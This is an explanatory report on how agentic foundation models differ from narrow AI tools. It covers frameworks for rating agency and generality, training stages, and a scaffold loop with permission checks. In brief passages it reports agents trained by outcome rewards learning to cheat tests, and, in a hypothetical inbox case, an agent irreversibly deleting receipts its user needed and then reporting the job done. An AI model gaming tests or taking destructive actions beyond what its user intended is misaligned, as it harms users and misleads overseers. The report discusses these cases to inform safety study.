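# How agentic foundation models are compared with narrow AI tools, and why it matters for safety

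## What are narrow AI tools, foundation models and AI agents?

A narrow AI tool is built for one kind of task, such as ranking search results or identifying birds from photographs, and a person or a fixed program uses its output. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt or instruct it to do many tasks. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people first encountered these models as chatbots, which answer a question and then wait for the next one. Developers have since put the same kind of model inside software that lets it run programs, browse the web and send messages. A model working in this way is usually called an AI agent.

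Safety researchers compare agents with tools largely because people have less chance to catch an agent's mistake before it has consequences. If a bird classifier gets a species wrong, someone normally reads the answer before it has any effect, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes the heightened risk from agents to this reduced chance to intervene before a failure does harm. Agents built on foundation models also differ from narrow tools in how many things they can do, which has separate effects.

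### Narrow AI tools

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess.

The bird classifier is narrow because of how it is trained. Its developers collect photographs, pay people to label each one with its species, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. The finished model can return only the species on its list, so it will identify even a bicycle as a bird. To make it recognize mushrooms, the developers would need labelled photographs of mushrooms and another round of training.

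A narrow system can still be extremely good at its task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces Morris and colleagues' table of "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work). The table's category for narrow systems that outperform every human includes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

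A narrow system can also act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, but a self-driving car is not a narrow AI *tool* in the sense above, because it steers and brakes without waiting for anyone to read its output.

### Foundation models and generality

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for systems such as GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. These models differ from others in the first and largest stage of their training, called pretraining, in which the correct answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels.

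In one version of pretraining, a program takes a sentence from a huge collection of text, blanks out a word and has the model guess it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example "I like ___ sprouts". The program compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right word a little more likely next time, then repeats this with another sentence. GPT models learn from a close variant, guessing the next word from the words before it. Neither method requires people to label the text. Labelling is slow and expensive, and its cost had limited how much data earlier models could learn from.

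A model trained to guess words can do many jobs because its training text covers many subjects. Guessing well about sprouts takes a little knowledge of vegetables. Guessing well in a physics textbook takes some physics, and in a file of computer code it takes a grasp of what the code is doing. The developers don't set these as separate tasks. The model picks up the skills to the extent that they reduce its errors, and the same parameters serve all of them.

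People can then use those skills by describing a task in ordinary language. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, could take on a new task this way, whereas the bird classifier would need new data and new training. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for this ability or anticipated it. They rated its work on a wide range of tasks as no better than "passable", but models have improved enormously since.

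Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished, and other developers build on it by instructing it or training it further for a particular use. As a result, every system built on the model can inherit its defects, and the model's makers cannot list its uses in advance. They remark that the social effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a model that others may adapt in unforeseen ways. Both problems can arise even if the model takes no action itself.

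The line between narrow and general AI is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes that a regulator could judge a model by the breadth of its training data or by the range of tasks it can serve. By the first test, a model trained on text from across the web would count as general, while one trained only on weather data would not. By the second, a language model would count as more general than a model that only generates music, because it has far more uses. The paper acknowledges that breadth is hard to define precisely.

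Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, is probably better treated as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system has mastered a single task, such as playing one game. Level 2 covers a family of closely related tasks, level 3 covers several domains that require different abilities, level 4 covers most domains of human mental work, and level 5 covers all of them.

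AlphaFold shows why it helps to rate generality on a scale. Morris and colleagues listed the 2021 version as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped protein fragments. They disagree partly because they classified different versions. The remaining disagreement mostly disappears on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a predictor of molecular structures would be at about level 2, which is broader than a chess program but much narrower than a language model that can discuss proteins, contract law and plumbing.

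### AI agents

An AI agent is a model placed in a software loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is done or the software stops it. In an example adapted from *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, a user asks an agent to make the bank transfer described in an email to Alice, leaving the steps to the model. The software around the model, called its scaffold, gives it the user's instruction and the available functions. The model requests a search of the user's email, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the message. The model finds the amount and account number in the message and requests the transfer. When the bank's confirmation comes back, the model ends the task.

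Beyond this core, definitions vary considerably. In *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) counts around ten in a single OECD report. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote two leading developers whose definitions differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and decides how to use the software available to it.

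These definitions can classify the same system differently. For example, a program that feeds each morning's customer complaints to a language model and emails out the replies arguably fits OpenAI's definition, because it accomplishes a task on the company's behalf without human involvement. It doesn't fit Anthropic's, because the program, rather than the model, determines every step. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, is looser than either. It includes anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, even a thermostat.

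The word "agentic" also has more than one meaning. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents coordinate over long periods. More commonly, and in the rest of this report, "agentic" refers to agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing and taking actions. This vagueness affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe, some people hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

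As of late 2026, agents are ordinary consumer products. *Sapien* names Muse and Gemini Spark among the commercial personal assistants and OpenClaw and Hermes among the open-source ones, all meant for a wide range of tasks. Casper and colleagues report that releases accelerated sharply in 2025 as agents became more autonomous, and that OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. They add that doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption.

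### Two axes and four systems

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and agency is the degree to which it pursues goals through its own actions. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, as the following four examples show.

| | Low agency: a person decides what to do with the output | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Protein-structure predictor | Automated trading program |
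| **General** | Chat model without software access | Coding agent |

The protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns a predicted shape. A biologist then decides whether to believe the prediction and whether to run an experiment. The trading program reads prices and places orders, often faster than any person could approve them, and it can do nothing else. Its column is headed "acts by itself" because it certainly acts, but a simple trading program may follow fixed rules with no planning. Whether that amounts to much agency depends on which components one includes in agency.

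The chat model can explain a tax form, draft a poem or write a computer program, but it only produces text. If it writes a program that would delete the wrong files, no files are deleted unless a user runs it. The chat model can still influence people and cause harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that ChatGPT-3.5, in its early stand-alone version, could not act online but could affect the world through what its users came to think and decide. A coding agent may contain the same model, but when a user asks it to fix a bug, the agent itself opens the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

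The scores that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to real systems support treating generality and autonomy as separate axes. They put AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at level 1 for generality and level 3 for autonomy, by which they mean the capacity to act without outside direction. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general but less autonomous, at level 3 for generality and level 2 for autonomy. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and AlphaGo can act only within a game of Go. The self-driving car is a more persuasive example, since it is narrow but acts on public roads.

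Not everyone separates generality from agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four properties that make up AI agency, while Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions do not include it. If someone added up a system's scores on the four properties, a chat model could gain on a trading program just by covering more subjects, with no change in what it can do to the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by reporting the four scores separately, as a profile of each system. For questions about safety, it seems clearer to leave generality out of agency.

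"Agentic foundation models" sit in the bottom right corner of the grid and "narrow AI tools" in the top left, so they differ both in whether they act and in how many different things they can do. If coding agents turn out to cause more harm than protein-structure predictors, we could not tell from this comparison which difference was the cause. The remedies would differ as well. One is to take away a coding agent's ability to run code, which leaves a very capable chat model. Another is to keep its ability to act but confine it to a single task, which gives something closer to the trading program.

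Comparisons within a row or column are more informative. The chat model and the coding agent are about equally general, so a difference in risk between them has much more to do with agency. When both run on the same model, this is close to a controlled comparison. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one foundation model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and the software around it. The trading program and the coding agent both act and differ mainly in breadth, although the coding agent usually also plans more.

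In practice, generality and agency have increased together, which is why people so often compare narrow tools with agentic foundation models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but it expects the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents anyway, because keeping people involved is expensive and slow. If that is right, general systems that aren't agents (the bottom left corner of the grid) may be technically possible, but commercial pressure would push developers to make them agents.

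### Three meanings of "tool"

The word "tool" has three conflicting senses in this subject. In "narrow AI tool" it means a whole AI system that does one kind of task for whoever uses its output.

In "tool call", "tool" means software that an agent can use, such as a web search, a calculator or a payment function. Lassiter and Bent define a tool call as a response from the agent that starts such a tool. The tool may or may not contain AI. For example, a coding agent that runs AlphaFold is making a tool call to a narrow AI tool.

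"Tool AI" is a proposed kind of powerful AI that works out and explains options but leaves every action to people. It need not be narrow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes tool AI as a combination of general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed human control. This sense of "tool" conflicts with the previous one. A chat model that gains access to email, a web browser and a bank account has more tools in the programmer's sense, but is further from being a tool AI.

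## What makes one AI system more agentic than another?

A coding agent is clearly more agentic than a protein-structure predictor, but a trading program and a chat model are harder to compare. The trading program can act and the chat model can plan, but neither can do both. Which one is more agentic depends on what agency consists of and how much each part counts.

Researchers have treated agency in AI as a matter of degree since at least 1995. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings were the first to do so, by distinguishing a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion required a system to work autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take initiative. The stronger one added human-like mental states. Most recent accounts leave out mental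 states and divide agency into components that a system can have more or less of.

### Four accounts of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define an agent. They list four characteristics instead, and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- *Underspecification* is how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
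- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

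A literature review illustrates the difference. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic, so the user no longer has to decide which papers matter but also loses control over that decision.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four parts. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Environmental complexity is how complicated a setting it can succeed in, such as one that involves several parties or long stretches of time. Adaptability is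 how well it copes with the unexpected. Independent execution is how reliably it achieves its goals with little human intervention.

Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Their definition depends on how reliably a system achieves its goals, so an assistant that often made this kind of mistake would be less agentic. It would rate no lower on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, though, because it would still be spending the user's money.

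Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose generality scale appeared above, also rate systems on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Autonomy runs from level 0, where the system depends entirely on the person in charge, to level 5, where it does everything without oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. A financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. The efficacy score combines the size of the system's effect with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system can affect the outside world only through people. Goal complexity rises from having no goal to pursuing one goal directly, then to balancing many subgoals, and finally to generating new goals.

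They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software, the same rating as the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 for generality and one level higher on each of the other three components.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes three "pillars" of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that fits those preferences. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

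By their definition, a classifier has no preference among answers if its training only fits its probabilities to the observed data, but it does have one if its developers artificially give one class double weight. Doubling the weight on eagles, for example, would make the bird classifier more likely to label a doubtful photograph "eagle", for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

| | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Fornasiere and colleagues |
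|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness |
| **Effect on the world** | Directness of impact | Not separately | Efficacy | Affordances |
| **Working without guidance** | Underspecification | Independent execution, adaptability | Autonomy | Not separately |
| **Planning** | Long-term planning | Not separately | Within goal complexity | Not separately |
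| **Generality** | No | In part | Yes | No |
| **Intelligence** | No | No | No | Yes |

LawZero uses "goal-directedness" to mean whether a system prefers anything, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the similar-sounding "goal complexity" to mean how difficult a goal a system can handle. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo for goal complexity because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, whereas AlphaGo only tries to win at Go. But AlphaGo is a much clearer example of a system that pursues a goal.

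Accounts also differ on whether autonomy contributes to agency. Chan and colleagues deliberately separate the two. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so they call these robots autonomous but not agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would consider the same robots more agentic because of their autonomy.

### Are generality and intelligence part of agency?

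Shavit and colleagues state that agenticness is distinct from generality, but under two components of their definition, more general systems rate as more agentic. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve. For environmental complexity, they rate a program that plays every board game expertly above one that plays only chess. A chess program would therefore become more agentic just by learning draughts.

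Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition they survey mentions generality. They include it because a general agent can spread problems across many fields, while a specialised one may do serious damage in its own. This is a good reason for regulators to track generality, but it doesn't show that generality is a form of agency. A chat model that covers every subject can also spread problems widely.

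The disagreement about intelligence is partly between papers from the same group of researchers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and describes intelligence and agency as two things that AI developers have pursued together but could pursue separately. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues, including Bengio, made intelligence one of agency's three pillars. The change has limited importance because both papers aim for a system with a lot of intelligence and little agency, and a system that is high on only one pillar doesn't count as very agentic.

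One reason to include intelligence is that an unintelligent program with a goal and a bank account can waste money but can't steer events very far towards its goal. But if intelligence is simply added to a total, a protein-structure predictor becomes more agentic every time it becomes more accurate. It seems better to treat intelligence as a multiplier, which makes goals and affordances count for more and adds nothing where they are absent.

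Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see a closer connection between agency and intelligence. An agent acts on an expectation, observes what happens and corrects the expectation, so it learns by acting. They point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. If they are right, a developer who gives up agency also gives up one route to intelligence. Another route is learning from data, which made AlphaFold extremely good at prediction. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider AlphaFold an agent, because it only makes predictions.

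### Scoring the four systems

Chan and colleagues give no numbers, but their definitions are specific enough to try out on the four systems from the opening grid. The scores below, from 0 (none) to 3 (high), are rough judgements based on a fairly literal reading of the definitions. The trading program is a simple one with fixed rules.

| | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Sum |
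|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein-structure predictor** | 1: learned its own method, but answers one fixed question | 0: a biologist decides what to do with the result | 2: training minimised a measurable error | 0: makes one prediction and stops | 3 |
| **Trading program** | 0: programmers wrote the rules | 3: orders go through without approval | 2: orders serve profit, but the rules stay the same when they lose money | 0: each order follows from current prices | 5 |
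| **Chat model** | 2: can write a business plan without being told how | 0: nothing happens unless the user acts | 1: answers requests, with no single measurable target | 1: can lay out a plan but not carry it out | 4 |
| **Coding agent** | 3: the user names the bug and the agent finds the fix | 2: edits and runs code itself, though a person may review the result | 3: keeps trying until the tests pass | 3: each step depends on the results of earlier ones | 11 |

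Some of these scores are debatable. The protein predictor would score close to 0 for goal-directedness under LawZero's definition, because a model that only fits its predictions to the data has no preference about the answer. It would score higher under Chan and colleagues' wording, because its training had an obvious quantifiable objective.

The trading program's sum is slightly higher than the chat model's. If underspecification counts double, the chat model leads by 6 to 5. If directness counts double instead, the trading program leads by 8 to 4. Someone worried that nobody can stop a mistake in time would give more weight to directness, while someone worried that nobody can foresee what the system will do would give more to underspecification. The coding agent's lead is much more secure, because the trading program would overtake it only if directness counted for more than seven times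 as much as each of the other characteristics.

We could also multiply the four scores instead of adding them, which arguably fits Chan and colleagues' phrase "particularly in combination" better. The coding agent would then get 54 and the other three systems would get 0, because each of them lacks at least one characteristic entirely. This agrees with Fornasiere and colleagues' view that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the risk, but it hides all the differences among the other three systems.

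People who compile lists of agents need a cutoff rather than a score. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of agentic products, used Chan and colleagues' characteristics to leave out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), set firmer thresholds. An agent must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose which software to use, and change things on a computer as well as read them. It must also do most of its work independently and be general enough to adapt to new tasks. A system must meet every condition, so strength on one cannot make up for failing another. The generality requirement excludes agents that only write code, however autonomously they act. Staufer and colleagues chose it to concentrate on products with the broadest impact. That is a sensible aim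 for a catalogue, but it means that a system's exclusion is little indication of how agentic it is.

### Four hard cases

A thermostat scores 0 for underspecification and 0 for planning. But it scores 3 for directness, because nobody approves each switch of the heating, and 3 for goal-directedness, because it keeps a measurable quantity, the room's temperature, near a target. Its total of 6 puts it above both the chat model and the trading program, which is implausible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale has a similar problem, because it gives even a small effect on a physical environment a 3, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software access. They describe the scale as a heuristic that needs refinement.

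Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on the chosen reference frame, which includes where the system's boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having "the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and a rock as having "the goal of rolling downhill". We need a further principle to exclude such empty goals, and nothing in the rock or the thermostat supplies it. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to describe a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Describing a thermostat as an agent is of little use, because we can already predict everything it will do from its rule for switching the heating on and off.

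*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' account makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. This objection doesn't seem fatal, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still compare the speeds of two cars once we agree on one. The gap in the account, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, is that it offers no settled way to choose a frame.

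A chess engine is a much better candidate for having a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues use its preference for winning over losing to illustrate goal-directedness, and it also looks many moves ahead. Shavit and colleagues name Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an early agentic system. But a chess engine can only move pieces. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, which is similarly limited, an efficacy score of 1. A system that has a strong goal and plans well can evidently pose little danger if its affordances are narrow enough.

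A satnav's route planner searches the road network for the fastest way to the driver's destination. The driver doesn't specify the route (2 for underspecification), travel time is a clear objective (3), and each turn depends on the ones before it (2 for planning). The driver does all the driving, so directness is 0. The total of 7 is higher than that of any system in the table except the coding agent, although most people would consider a route planner a plain tool. A driverless car with such a planner takes the turns itself, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car at 4 each for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Both the planner and the car work towards an objective, so much of the difference between them is whether a driver carries out the plan.

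The chat model is hard to rate when its user does everything it says. Suppose a shop owner pastes in the day's sales figures every evening and orders whatever stock the model recommends, without thinking about it. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, directness is still 0 because a human is in the loop. In practice, the shop spends its money much as it would if the model placed the orders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle this case better, because they give a system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment 4 for efficacy, the same as the Waymo car.

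Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries also applies here. The model alone only produces text, but the model and the shop owner, treated as one system, act directly on the world. Both boundaries are valid, but for safety it matters more how often the owner would notice a bad instruction and refuse it. An owner who never refuses provides almost no protection against the model's mistakes. Even an obedient owner is slow, though, and might still balk at an order for ten thousand umbrellas, which a purchasing program with no such check would send.

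### Is agency a quantity at all?

Some sociologists and anthropologists would call this scoring misguided. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and that doing so is closely tied to holding one another accountable. They reject the idea that a system contains agency in larger or smaller amounts, citing the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They criticise Chan and colleagues and OpenAI for treating agency as a property that can increase, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying uncritically on definitions from AI research. As a test, they ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think at least some of these questions still sound absurd.

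This objection is partly right, because the trading program and the chat model swap ranks when the weights change, and the accounts above give no way to determine which weights are correct. Chai and Railton respond by replacing the single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representing its surroundings, directing itself at goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has some of these capacities, though only to a low degree. *Active Inference* (2026) likewise objects to numbered levels of autonomy because they present something with several dimensions as a single spectrum.

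Profiles still allow some comparisons. The coding agent scores higher than the chat model on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, so it is more agentic however we weight them. The trading program and the chat model each score higher on at least one characteristic, so there may be no answer as to which is more agentic overall. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the trading program acts without approval and the chat model doesn't.

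The claim that people only ascribe agency to AI systems is less convincing when applied to the separate components of agency. A coding agent's permissions determine whether it can delete a file without asking, however people regard the agent. Timaite and Castelle could reply that this isn't agency in the sense that matters to social science. That may be so, but it would be a disagreement about the word "agency" and wouldn't change what the coding agent can do.

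Timaite and Castelle's worry about blame is more serious. If companies persuade the public that AI systems are agents, they may find it easier to blame the systems when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues anticipate this and separate agency from responsibility. They compare a company that deploys an AI system to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. But these are proposals about how responsibility should work, and a company's lawyers may well argue otherwise, so the risk remains even if Timaite and Castelle's account of agency is wrong.

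Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, objects to calling AI an agent. She argues that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity (the last two mean, roughly, regulating one's own conduct and reflecting on it). She holds that machines currently cannot do these things, so AI is a tool and should stay under human control. In her view, calling AI a "collaborator" blurs the difference between persons and artefacts.

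Agency can also be understood in a weaker sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly don't require an agent to have mental states like a human's. For example, a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without having beliefs about the room as a person would. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal from moral agency, so one can ask whether an AI system could be a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one.

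Margaryan's alternative also loses a distinction that safety researchers need. If we call every AI system a tool, we need another word to distinguish the coding agent, which can run the code it writes, from the chat model, which can't. Chan and colleagues share many of her concerns about human control but draw the opposite conclusion. They warn that people who think AI can never have agency will not recognise when they are handing over their own agency.

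## How does a foundation model become an agent?

The chat model and the coding agent in the opening grid may contain the same foundation model. Developers turn the chat model into the agent partly by training the model further, which changes its weights (parameters), and partly by writing a scaffold that connects it to other software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book about training language models, gives the usual order of training as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The stages after pretraining are called post-training.

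### Pretraining: predicting what people write

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If you ask it for the capital of France, it may carry on with "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training text usually came in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares how two versions of a small model from the company Mistral respond to the same instruction. The base version continues the instruction as text, while the version with further training answers it.

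A base model makes a poor assistant, but people pursuing goals wrote much of the text it learned from. A repair log, for example, might record a bug report, a diagnosis, a failed fix and then a better one. Learning what a competent engineer would try next helps a model predict the next line of the log. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such records give a model a head start at acting, because they already contain solutions and corrections that an agent would otherwise need a lot of trial and error to discover.

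These goals change from one document to the next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many different characters. A base model can continue the diary of an ambitious politician or of a man who never gets out of bed, and nothing in its training favours either character.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models could work as agents without post-training. They wrote each task as an unfinished log of thoughts, commands and results, took the first three steps from a post-trained model, and let the base model continue. Whenever it wrote a command, the scaffold ran it and pasted the real output into the log. With one attempt per bug, six open base models fixed between 7% and 38% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

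Not all of this ability came from human writing. Qin and colleagues also tracked one of their own models through pretraining. It fixed 10% of the bugs before its data included records of agents at work, and 27% after the stage that introduced them. That stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so the records may not explain all of the improvement. The 10% is probably the better guide to what a model learns from ordinary text, though the data before that stage also included some examples of following instructions.

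### Fine-tuning: becoming an assistant

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of its own answers and train it towards the ones people preferred. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as drawing out one character, the Assistant, from the many the model can play, and refining it.

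This gives the model's output a consistent direction. A user can ask for a polite letter to a landlord without specifying the wording, which is a modest degree of what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. The user still sets the goal, and the model stops once it has answered.

Developers can use the same method to teach a model to act, by changing the demonstrations. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes fine-tuning on trajectories that include tool calls, checks and corrected failures, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes as well as to answer questions. Some developers add agent data earlier, before any fine-tuning. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model trained this way beat an ordinary base model when both were fine-tuned on the same data. This held for each of three datasets, with an average gain of about 6%. The choice of fine-tuning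 data still made a significant difference.

### Reinforcement learning: rewarding results

A demonstration shows a model which steps to take, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning supplies only a task and a check on the result. On a coding task, the model makes several attempts, each of which may take dozens of steps. A program tests the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to know which steps helped. Behaviors that tend to lead to success become more common, including rereading an error message, trying a second approach, and cheating in ways the test misses. Because outcome rewards can reinforce cheating, some researchers want to train general models without them.

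This kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. Suppose an agent should abandon its current approach, and does so successfully in 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one such success is about 15% in a group of 16 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and about 92% in a group of 256. If the success rate is one in a million, even the larger group will almost never contain an example to learn from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a count of this kind, which researchers can calculate from the base model before training, predicted which of 400 training runs would pick up a new behaviour.

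The same paper examines whether reinforcement learning makes agents stubborn. Reinforcement learning mostly led them to switch approaches more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the pretraining data, the agents failed to discover it during reinforcement learning and switched even less often. An agent's persistence therefore depends partly on its pretraining data.

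### The scaffold and the agent loop

After all this training, the model still only produces text, and the scaffold carries out its requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A simplified loop of the same kind, with a step limit added, looks like this:

```
history = [developer's instructions, available functions, user's request]

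repeat up to 200 times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to user and stop

    if permitted(reply.tool_call):
        result = run(reply.tool_call)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    add result to history

    if history is too long:
        history = summarise(history)
```

In the line `reply = model(history)`, the foundation model chooses what to do, and ordinary software does nearly everything else. The model also decides when the task is finished, because the loop ends as soon as the model replies without a tool call. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

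The history serves as the agent's working memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a summary. If a user wrote "keep everything from my sister" 150 steps ago and the summary leaves it out, the model may have no record of the instruction.

The list of functions determines what the agent can do. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts these functions by purpose, drawing on a workshop with about 140 experts. Some, such as internet search, let a model perceive its surroundings. Others, such as calculators and long-term memory, help it reason. The rest let it act, for example by running code, logging in to accounts, making phone calls or moving a robotic arm. One function may start a sub-agent, which is another copy of the loop with its own history. An agent sorting ten years of email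 could give each year to a different sub-agent.

### One inbox, three set-ups

Suppose a self-employed designer has 4,000 emails and asks a model to tidy her inbox and get rid of what she doesn't need. The following cases use the same weights and differ only in the functions and the `permitted` check.

In the text-only case, the list of functions is empty, so the designer pastes in her senders and subject lines. The model recommends archiving the newsletters and deleting receipts more than two years old. Its reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends after one pass. She needs the receipts for her taxes, so she keeps them and spends an hour archiving the newsletters by hand.

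**Approval.** The model can search, read, move, archive and delete emails. The `permitted` check allows searching and reading, but everything else needs the designer's approval. The model finds 1,900 newsletters and proposes archiving them, and she clicks yes. It then proposes deleting 340 receipts. She clicks no and types "I need these for tax". Her refusal goes into the history, and on the next pass the model proposes moving the receipts to a folder. The whole job takes her ten minutes if she reads each request carefully, but she may stop reading them carefully after the thirtieth.

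If the `permitted` check allows everything, the model acts freely. It deletes the receipts at step 12 and reports at step 60 that the inbox is tidy. The designer finds out when she does her taxes, and by then the mail service may have permanently erased the receipts. Agents have caused similar losses in real use, including in at least one user's inbox.

The model's judgement about receipts is equally bad in each case. The set-ups differ mainly in directness of impact, which is zero when the model only produces text and close to the maximum when it acts freely. Access also lets the model plan over many steps, because it can base each action on what the previous one turned up. NIST distinguishes read-only access from constrained and full permission to change things, which suggests that the designer could also sensibly let the model search the whole inbox but not alter it.

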